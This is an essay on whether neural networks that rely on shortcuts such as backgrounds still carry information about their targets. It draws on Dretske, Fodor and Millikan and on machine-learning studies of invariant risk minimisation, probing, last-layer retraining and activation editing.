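### Bacteria and the cases to count

Millikan's marine bacteria use tiny internal magnets to follow the earth's magnetic field down to water that is poor in oxygen, because the oxygen near the surface is toxic to them. Whether the magnets carry information about magnetic north or about water without oxygen depends on the choice of circumstances.

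Aydede argues that both answers are right under different channel conditions. If we hold only the bacterium's inner workings fixed, the magnets carry information about magnetic north, as Dretske said in 1986, because in the southern hemisphere they would still point north, even though north there is upwards, towards the oxygen. If we also hold the northern hemisphere fixed, the magnets carry information about water without oxygen. Many counterfactuals still hold under that restriction. For example, a bacterium moved from the Aegean to the Norwegian Sea would still swim away from the oxygen. Aydede calls this regularity a local law, and thinks that our interests and purposes determine which conditions to hold fixed. Once we have chosen them, what the magnets carry information about is objective.

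What a detector in a network carries information about also depends on which circumstances we hold fixed. If we hold only the network's weights fixed, a grass detector carries information about grass, which lets us predict its response to an empty meadow. If we also hold fixed the pastures of the training pictures, it carries information about cows, which helps to explain why training produced it. The two descriptions are compatible, but they support different predictions.

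In probabilistic theories, the same choice is called the *reference class problem*, because a probability depends on which cases we count. Scarantino illustrates it with a bacterium called Little John, whose magnet points north. The probability that there is less oxygen in that direction is close to 1 if we count only bacteria in the northern hemisphere, but about a half if we count equal numbers from both hemispheres.

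Millikan eventually settled on counting only the cases that the animal or its species has sampled. *Natural Signs* (Millikan, 2012) therefore treats natural information as an affordance, something that the surroundings offer to a particular animal or species. Scarantino calls the proposal about samples insightful. It works well for bacteria, which mostly live where their ancestors lived. For a network, though, "the cases it has sampled" could mean the training pictures or the pictures its users later give it. If it means the training pictures, the defender of shortcuts is right, because the grass was an excellent sign in those pictures.

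Shea avoids this ambiguity by separating explanation from prediction. To explain how a system came to behave as it does, we need to know how strong the correlation was in the region where evolution or learning established the behaviour. To predict whether the behaviour will succeed, we need to know how strong the correlation is in the region where the system will operate. For a network, the first region is where the training data came from, and the second is wherever people use the network.

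### What the network learned, and what it would do now

Philosophers also disagree about whether a state's history matters to its content. Dretske thinks it does. For example, a teacher might show a child birds and other animals and correct the child's mistakes until a state in the child's head responds consistently to the information that a thing is a bird. On Dretske's account, that training gives the state its content, so if the child later calls an aeroplane a bird, the state misrepresents the aeroplane.

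On this view, the relevant circumstances seem to be those of training. Suppose a network trains on pictures in which every cow is on grass and every other animal is on sand, until its "cow" activation always accompanies cows. One might conclude that the activation means "cow" and that the network misrepresents an empty pasture if the activation is high there.

But Dretske's own discussion of water points to a different conclusion. Everything that a child learns to call water contains oxygen atoms, and a law guarantees this, but the child does not learn the concept of oxygen. The concept the child learns depends on which properties of the examples cause the child's response. To find out, we can show the child things that contain oxygen but are not water, such as rust. In the network's case, greenness caused the response. By the same reasoning, the network learned to detect grass, and its activation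 correctly indicates grass in the empty pasture, even though the developers' label for the activation is wrong.

The rust was not part of the lessons, so to establish what they taught, Dretske has to ask how the child would respond to something new. Another difficulty is that Dretske's account relies, as Aydede notes, on a learning period in which no mistakes are allowed, and few networks have one. In the invented collection of cows and camels, 50 of the camels stood on grass, so a grass detector was an imperfect sign of cows throughout its training.

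Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin style*, objected to the idea of a learning period. One of the two objections described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* is that learning has no clear end, since children go on mixing correct and incorrect uses of a word. This objection matters less for a network, whose weights stop changing on a definite date unless the developers resume training.

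The other objection is more serious. Suppose a student who has just finished learning to recognise dogs sees a fox and takes it for a dog. If the fox had appeared just before the end of the lessons, the student would have responded in the same way. We might therefore say that the student learned "dog or fox" and is right about the fox. Dretske can't appeal to the teacher's intention to teach "dog", because his theory is supposed to explain what thoughts are about without relying on anyone's thoughts.

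A horse in a meadow is the network's equivalent of the fox. If one had appeared during training, the "cow" activation would have been high. Dretske could reply that training would then have corrected the network, because the label "horse" would have produced an error that changed the weights. Developers can test this by adding such pictures and training again. But that would produce a different network, and the existing one would still respond to meadows.

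In a later remark that Aydede quotes, Fodor concluded that a state's history is irrelevant and that "it's the counterfactuals that count for content". In Fodor's theory, a state means "dog" if dogs cause it by law and anything else that causes it does so only because dogs do. Foxes cause the state because they look like dogs. If dogs stopped causing it, foxes would too, but dogs could still cause it if foxes stopped. Fodor calls this *asymmetric dependence* and requires it to hold among the current laws, however the student acquired the state.

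On this theory, a unit that responds to grass seems to mean "grass". Cows in a field make it fire only because grass does. If it stopped responding to grass, it would stop responding to cows in fields, but if farmers kept all their cows indoors, it would still respond to grass. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a problem with causes that come between an object and the response to it, such as the image of a dog on the retina. For the network, this suggests that the unit means only a pattern of pixels, since grass affects it only through such patterns.

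A unit that responds to a cow's outline is a harder case. It fires for real cows and for life-size plastic ones, and each response depends on the other, because any change that removed one would remove both. The dependence is therefore symmetric, and Fodor's theory gives no reason to prefer real cows. Aydede argues that when someone cannot tell two things apart, Fodor's theory makes the content "one or the other". The unit would then mean "cow or plastic cow". Fodor tried to avoid such results by excluding encounters that could not really happen, such as those with a lookalike substance too far away to reach in a lifetime. Aydede asks whether this excludes a substance that lies along a passable mountain route that everyone avoids because of a taboo, or one that people will be able to reach in twenty generations. Fodor replied that his theory needed only the notion of a local law and that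 he did not have to provide a criterion. This leaves the choice of circumstances as open as it was for the bacteria. *Naturalizing Semantics* argues that error is a problem for both philosophers' theories.

Networks provide evidence that children can't, because developers can give many networks exactly the same lessons. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained groups of networks on the same data and varied only the random numbers used in training (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*). Networks for detecting an eye disease caused by diabetes scored almost equally on ordinary test images, but their scores differed much more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The same lessons had produced different dispositions, which the ordinary test images didn't reveal.

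Fodor's emphasis on present dispositions is therefore the better guide for predicting what a network will do. The training history is still useful as evidence of which cues the network may have learned and which conditions kept those cues reliable, but it doesn't replace testing the finished network.

### Correlations that hold across environments

Machine-learning researchers have tried to measure the range of circumstances in which a correlation holds. They collect data from several sources, which they call *environments*, and look for a correlation that is the same in all of them. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known method and tested it on coloured digits.

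"Invariant Risk Minimization" labelled pictures of handwritten digits as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9), then switched a quarter of the labels, so even a perfect reader of digits would match only 75% of the labels. It also coloured each digit red or green according to its label after any switch, but reversed the colour for 20% of the pictures in one training environment, 10% in a second and 90% in the test environment.

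| Rule | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Follow the colour | 80% | 90% | 10% |

Ordinary training pools the two training environments. Colour is right 85% of the time in the pooled data, so the network learns to rely on it. Arjovsky and colleagues instead divided the network into two parts. One part, Φ, turns the picture into features, and the other, *w*, turns the features into an answer. If *R*ᵉ is the average loss in environment *e*, the aim is to

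minimise Σₑ *R*ᵉ(*w* ∘ Φ), provided that the same *w* is the best possible one for Φ in every environment.

The loss depends on the network's confidence as well as on whether it is right. If Φ keeps only the colour, the best confidence is 80% in the first training environment and 90% in the second, so no single *w* is best in both. The same is true if Φ keeps both colour and shape, because the best confidence when they agree is about 92% in the first environment and 96% in the second. If Φ keeps only the shape, the best confidence is 75% in both environments, so the same *w* is best in both.

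Because this problem is very hard to solve exactly, Arjovsky and colleagues used a penalty instead. They multiplied the network's output by a number *w*, set it to 1, and measured how steeply the loss in each environment would change if *w* changed. The slope is zero when the network's confidence already suits that environment. Training then minimises

Σₑ [ *R*ᵉ(Φ) + λ × (slope of *R*ᵉ(*w* × Φ) at *w* = 1)² ],

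where λ sets the weight of the penalty.

| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The new method came fairly close to the 75% that is possible without colour, although nobody had told the network which cue to avoid. It did so because the strength of the colour cue differed between the training environments. If colour had been wrong for 20% of the pictures in both, the best confidence for predictions based on colour would have been 80% in both. Colour would then have met the condition, and the method would have preferred it to shape because it gave a lower loss.

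So the method measures stability only over circumstances that differ among the environments. Similarly, a biologist who sampled the Aegean and the Norwegian Sea would find a stable correlation between magnetic north and water without oxygen, but could not tell from those samples that it fails in the southern hemisphere.

A feature can also have a stable correlation with the label without affecting it. In Eisenstein's artificial restaurant reviews, the verdict never depends on the dish, but "pizza" could appear with praise equally often in every city. Conversely, a word can affect the verdict even if its correlation with the verdict varies. If reviewers in one city often write "wasn't delicious" and reviewers in another rarely do, "delicious" predicts praise much better in the second city, yet changing that word reverses the verdict in both. Comparing environments shows how well a feature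 predicts the label in each, but only a swap test can show whether the label stays the same when the feature changes.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, showed that in the linear models they studied, the method needs more environments than there are independent ways for the unwanted features to vary. Otherwise, a rule that uses those features can satisfy the condition and have a lower loss than one that ignores them. The digits had only one unwanted feature, colour, and two environments. The backgrounds of real photographs vary in light, season, vegetation, camera and much else, and a developer may have data from only three or four places. The paper also showed that, for more flexible models, a rule can come very close to meeting the condition in training and still behave like an ordinarily trained one on most data that differ enough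 from the training environments.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four people who had proposed the method, then compared it with many others in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They used seven datasets and tuned each method with equal care. On average, no method beat ordinary training by more than about a percentage point. One difficulty is choosing settings such as λ. If developers choose them by accuracy in the training environments, they will favour settings that make the network rely on colour, which is right 85% of the time there, rather than shape, which is right 75% of the time. If they choose by accuracy in the test environment, they are using the circumstances that the method was meant to prepare for. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found a clear advantage for invariant risk minimisation on the coloured digits only when they chose settings by accuracy in the test environment.

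Later work helps explain why ordinary training does so well. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, studied 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health and employment. In every task, models using all available features did better in new places than models limited to features that plausibly cause the outcome. Salaudeen and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argued that many popular tests contain no change that would make a shortcut harmful, so avoiding one doesn't improve a method's score.

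These results partly support the defence of shortcuts, because a correlation with no direct causal link to the target can remain useful in many new places, and removing it can lower accuracy. But the results cover only the places researchers happened to test. The coloured digits show what happens when a correlation reverses, and average accuracy over places where it doesn't reverse gives no estimate of that risk.

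### Animals take shortcuts too

Another defence is that animals also use shortcuts, and nobody denies that they get information about the world. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) retell a story they heard from a colleague about rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze but were smelling the paint. Comparative psychologists, they explain, call this *unintended cue learning*. The rats made no mistake about the maze, because the smell reliably indicated which wall was which as long as each colour had its own paint. The experimenters mistakenly took success in the maze for good colour vision.

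Stegmann describes experiments by Robert Rescorla in which rats learned to associate a tone with an electric shock. When the tone raised the probability of a shock from 0 to 40%, the rats learned the association as strongly as they could. They learned it almost as well when the probability rose from 0 to 20%, but hardly at all when it was 20% with or without the tone. So the rats responded to a raised probability, not merely to tones and shocks occurring together. But according to Stegmann, neither individual learning nor evolution is sensitive to whether a correlation has an underlying cause, so an animal can learn from an accidental correlation as readily as from a lawful one.

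Animals may also ignore a good cue once they have another. If a rat has learned that a noise predicts a shock, and a light then accompanies the noise, the rat does not learn to expect a shock from the light alone. Psychologists call this *blocking*. Geirhos and colleagues compare it to networks that rely on a single predictive pixel and ignore the rest of the picture.

The comparison shows that relying on a shortcut does not prevent a system from having information, since otherwise rats would have no information about their mazes. But animals and most networks find different connections easy to learn. After becoming ill, quails that had drunk blue water learned to avoid it, but those that had drunk flavoured water did not learn to avoid the flavour. Rats can link illness with a sweet taste, but not with a noise or flashing lights. These preferences presumably evolved because some cues predicted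 illness better than others where the animals' ancestors fed.

Most organisms also stay in the kind of place where their cues work, while developers may use a network in settings unlike the one its training images came from. An organism that leaves its usual surroundings can fail just as badly. A magnetic bacterium from the northern hemisphere, if moved to southern waters, follows its internal magnets up into oxygen-rich water that kills it.

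## Checking whether the network carries information it does not use

When a network labels a duck in a forest "landbird", the mistake suggests it relied on the trees. But its earlier layers may still have carried plenty of information about the bird, such as its shape, and the last layer, which produces the answer, may have given that information too little weight. To find out, researchers have to look at the activations in the earlier layers.

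### Reading a property from the activations

The usual method is *probing*. Researchers freeze a trained network's weights, run pictures through it and record the activations of one layer. They then train a small separate classifier, the probe, to predict some property of each picture, such as the kind of bird, from those activations alone. If the probe does well on new pictures, the activations carry information about that property, at least for similar pictures. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes training a probe as estimating the mutual information between the activations and the property.

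Probes are a natural tool for informational theories because they test whether a network's activations carry information about a property. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. As *Representation in large language models* (2025) summarises them, the pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and misrepresentation must be possible. A probe tests only the first criterion.

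Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, discuss Othello-GPT, a language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. Probes trained on its activations classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank with an error rate of 1.7%. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that if representing means carrying information, nothing special prevents language models from representing the world.

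But the pixels of a photograph already carry at least as much information about the bird as any later layer, and a powerful enough probe could recognise the bird from the pixels alone. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish having information from having it in a usable format. The signals that leave the retina contain information about which object someone is looking at, but the brain has to process them further before a simple decoder could read that information. For this reason, researchers often use a linear probe, which only multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The last layer of an image classifier usually works the same way, so it could have used whatever a linear probe can read from its inputs.

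### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used this to repair networks that rely on shortcuts. They trained networks as usual on data with a known shortcut, then replaced the last layer with a new one trained on held-out examples with equal numbers from every group, leaving the earlier layers unchanged. About 500 pictures were enough for Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto water or forest backgrounds.

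They did the same with three other collections. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a person in a photograph has blond hair. Only 1% of the training pictures show blond men, so gender is a shortcut. In MultiNLI, the cue is again negation. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic online comments, and the cue is mention of a group such as Muslims or women.

| | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
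|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The averages fell because they give each group its share of the training data, where the cue is usually right.

Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks without any pictures of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. These networks got only 31.9% right in the worst group, but training a new last layer raised this to 89.9%. The activations already carried usable information about the birds, even though the Waterbirds training had not required the network to separate bird from background.

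Most of that information probably came from pretraining on ImageNet. With a new last layer, a network trained only on ImageNet reached 88.7% accuracy in the worst group. A new last layer raised the accuracy of a network trained only on Waterbirds, from random weights, from 6.9% to 53.9%, which is little better than guessing. The Waterbirds result therefore mainly shows that training on a shortcut did not erase information the network already had. CelebA is better evidence that such training can teach the intended feature, since networks that started from random weights improved there from 39.8% to 85.0%.

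### Features that training suppresses

Training can make unused information harder to read from a network's activations. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made pictures that each had one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, colour remained almost perfectly readable from the trained network's activations, but shape was harder to read in some layers than it had been before training. When shape and texture both predicted the label, the network favoured shape. In both cases, the favoured feature was the one that had been easier to read when the network's weights were still random.

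In another experiment, the inputs were lists of 32 zeros and ones with two features, each computed from its own half of the list. A single linear layer could extract the easy feature, while the difficult one depended on whether two of the digits were the same. The network relied on the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time and the difficult one matched it 90% of the time. Probes could read the difficult feature reliably only when the network was using it, and more flexible probes did little better. Probes could still recover a single input digit about 80% of the time, so much of the information about individual digits remained, but not whether the two digits were the same.

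Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar limit. They made pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half, and the vehicle determined the label. A new last layer could identify the vehicle well if the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training pictures, but not if it matched in all of them. With a perfect match, a new last layer did better when the bottom half showed something simpler, such as another digit. So a network may give a wrong answer because its last layer underweights a feature or because its earlier layers no longer provide it, and only a test of the activations will distinguish the two.

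### How a probe can mislead

A probe is a trained classifier, so it can learn a shortcut too. In the invented collection of cows and camels, a probe trained on a layer that contained only unit A, the grass detector, would identify cows with 95% accuracy on held-out pictures but only 50% on balanced ones.

Testing only on balanced pictures can lead to the opposite mistake of concluding that the layer has no information about cows when it does. Suppose the layer also contains unit B, the outline detector. A probe trained on the original collection will still follow A whenever A and B disagree, so it too will score 50% on balanced pictures. To find B, the researcher must both train and test the probe on pictures in which the ground does not predict the animal. Kirichenko and colleagues balanced the groups this way, and Hermann and Lampinen trained their visual probes on pictures with uncorrelated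 features.

Even a sound probe may find something that training did not put in the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses of the time found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. The paper warns that probing, and even causal analyses, can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

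Hermann and Lampinen could read colour perfectly from some layers of untrained networks, because changing the colour of a picture changes the activations even when the weights are random. This is lawful information about colour, but it is not evidence of learning. Kirichenko and colleagues checked for this by training a network only on the digits in the top half of each image. With a new last layer, it could tell coats from dresses in the bottom half with 92.1% accuracy, although it had never been trained on clothes. A network trained on both halves with a perfect shortcut did about as well, so its success did not show that it had learned anything about clothes.

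### Chance matches in large networks

The salmon's brain activity matched the pictures by chance, and such matches are more likely in a large layer. The layer that Kirichenko and colleagues retrained had 2,048 inputs. A linear probe with that many inputs, trained on only 500 pictures, can usually fit any set of labels, even random ones, so its accuracy on those pictures is not evidence that the network carries the information.

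Held-out pictures solve that problem unless researchers also use them to choose the best unit. Suppose all 2,048 units are unrelated to birds, each fires for a random half of pictures, and the test set contains 50 waterbirds and 50 landbirds. Each unit has about a 0.18% chance of matching at least 65 of the 100 labels, so three or four units will probably do so. The best of them would look like a weak waterbird detector, but its match with the labels would be as accidental as the one between Dretske's two telephones, and it should disappear on new pictures.

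Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found a related problem in comparisons between networks. The hypothesis in their title, proposed by Huh and colleagues in 2024, is that networks converge on a shared model of reality as they become more capable. Part of the evidence was that larger vision and language models arrange pictures and their captions in increasingly similar ways. Some of that similarity arises by chance. If two layers with *d*₁ and *d*₂ activations respond independently to *n* items, and all activations are uncorrelated with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the expected sum of the squared covariances between them is

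*d*₁ × *d*₂ / (*n* − 1).

Common measures of overall similarity between two layers tend to rise as the layers get wider, even if the layers are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which inflates the score further for deep networks.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the items, so that each picture was paired with the wrong caption, and repeating the comparison, including the search for the best layers. They counted only similarity above a threshold that shuffled data would rarely exceed. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this correction lowered the correlation between one common measure of overall similarity and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a measure of whether two networks agree on each item's nearest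 neighbours. This measure's chance score is much lower and does not depend on width. With ten neighbours and 1,024 items, it is 10/1,023, or about 1%.

There is good evidence that more capable models increasingly agree about which items are close together, but much less evidence that they share an overall arrangement. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute such disagreements to the use of stronger and weaker criteria, with agreement about neighbours among the weaker ones.

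Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, take these results to show that a philosophical worry has practical consequences. They say Gröger and colleagues prove that larger models have more possible spurious correlations between their activations and "target properties". This overstates the proof, which compares networks with each other, not with properties of the world. Still, the example of the 2,048 units shows a similar danger for probes.

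Landau and Keren's main argument, which does not depend on that proof, is that even a real similarity between networks leaves open what their states represent. This is the problem behind Fodor's "dog or fox". Two networks that both sorted birds by whether there was water around them could be very similar without either having learned much about birds. Shuffling tests only whether a result is due to chance, so it would not expose this problem, and a probe that detects grass instead of cows would easily pass.

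### The pattern of the knocks

A probe may find genuine information that the network does not use. Dretske uses a prearranged signal to explain the difference between carrying information and using it. Your friend has agreed to knock three times quickly, pause, and knock three times more. The pattern carries the information that your friend has arrived, while the pitch and loudness don't matter. If the pattern makes you believe that your friend is there, the information caused your belief.

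Your friend's knocks at the door may frighten a fly, rattle the windows and disturb the people upstairs. Any knocks about as loud would have done the same, so the information that your friend is there caused none of these effects. It also does not cause your belief that your friend is there if you would have taken any knock for your friend's. Your belief may be true, but Dretske denies that you know it if someone else could have been knocking.

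For Dretske, information causes an effect only if the property that carries the information is the one that produces the effect. So for information about the bird to cause the label, the label must depend on the particular feature of a layer's activations that carries that information. A layer can carry information about the bird and determine the label without meeting this condition. Baker and colleagues similarly observe that a state can be relevant to a system's goals and easy to decode, yet have no effect on what the system does.

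### Changing an activation

Researchers can test whether a network uses information by editing an activation without changing the input. Goldstein and Levinstein give two reasons to run such a test on Othello-GPT. Its activations might preserve only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned the rules and computed the board state from that list. The activations might also encode the board state in a form that the model does not use.

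In Goldstein and Levinstein's simplified example, one activation is 1 when a certain square on the board is black, 0 when it is blank and −1 when it is white. Researchers give the model a series of moves that makes the square black, then set the activation to −1. If the model predicts moves that fit a white piece on that square, it was probably using the activation to keep track of the board. Goldstein and Levinstein cite studies in which language models' outputs did depend on their activations in this way.

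These edits need controls, just as edits to pictures do. Setting an activation to a value that no real input produces may disrupt the network for reasons unrelated to the property. Copying a value from another real input is safer, as is checking that random edits of the same size have less effect. A lack of effect is also hard to interpret, since the network may carry the same information elsewhere and use that copy.

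A successful edit tests only the link from the activation to the output. Suppose a Waterbirds network has an activation that responds to water, and raising it changes the label from "landbird" to "waterbird". The edit shows that the network uses this activation, but someone who saw only the edit might take it for a waterbird detector. The activation is correlated with waterbirds because Sagawa and colleagues pasted most of them onto water, whereas in Othello the moves and the rules fully determine the board. Editing an activation cannot distinguish these two kinds of connection. Testing the activation's link to the world requires swapping the bird and the background in the picture separately.

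### A duck in the forest

A small invented network shows how the two links can come apart. Its last layer receives two activations. Activation *b* is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, whatever the background. Activation *w* is +1 for water, −1 for land and 0 for plain grey. The last layer calculates

score = *b* + 3*w*

and answers "waterbird" if the score is positive and "landbird" if it is negative.

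| Picture | *b* | *w* | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | +1 | +1 | +4 | Waterbird |
| Waterbird on land | +1 | −1 | −2 | Landbird |
| Landbird on water | −1 | +1 | +2 | Waterbird |
| Landbird on land | −1 | −1 | −4 | Landbird |

The network labels every picture by whether it shows water, so it gets only half of a balanced set right. But a probe trained on balanced pictures could identify every bird from *b*. Because *b* responds to the bird's anatomy, it changes when the bird is swapped but not when the background is. As long as the pictures contain no decoys or other lookalikes, *b* carries lawful information about the bird even by Dretske's strict 1981 definition.

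The duck in the forest has a score of −2. Changing *b* to −1 lowers the score to −4, and the label is still "landbird". Changing *w* to +1 raises the score to +4, and the label becomes "waterbird". As with the elephant's skin and outline, the stronger cue keeps the weaker one from changing the label. On a grey background *w* is 0, so *b* alone determines the label and the network makes no mistakes.

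Real networks can behave similarly. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the score for a Waterbirds picture was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. One network, trained only on birds against their usual backgrounds, classified 38.4% of the worst group of ordinary test pictures correctly, but 94% when the birds were on a grey background. Removing the background could only have helped if the last layer gave the bird some weight.

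The invented network also labels a duck on a pond correctly, but it would give the same label if *b* were −1. By Dretske's test, the information about the duck does not cause the correct answer, just as your friend's pattern of knocks does not cause your belief if any knock would have convinced you.

A new last layer that gave *w* a weight of 0 would classify all four kinds of picture correctly. The activations would carry the same information as before, but the label would now depend on the bird. If the network had only *w*, no new last layer could tell a duck from a sparrow on the same pond, and the developers would have to retrain the earlier layers as well.
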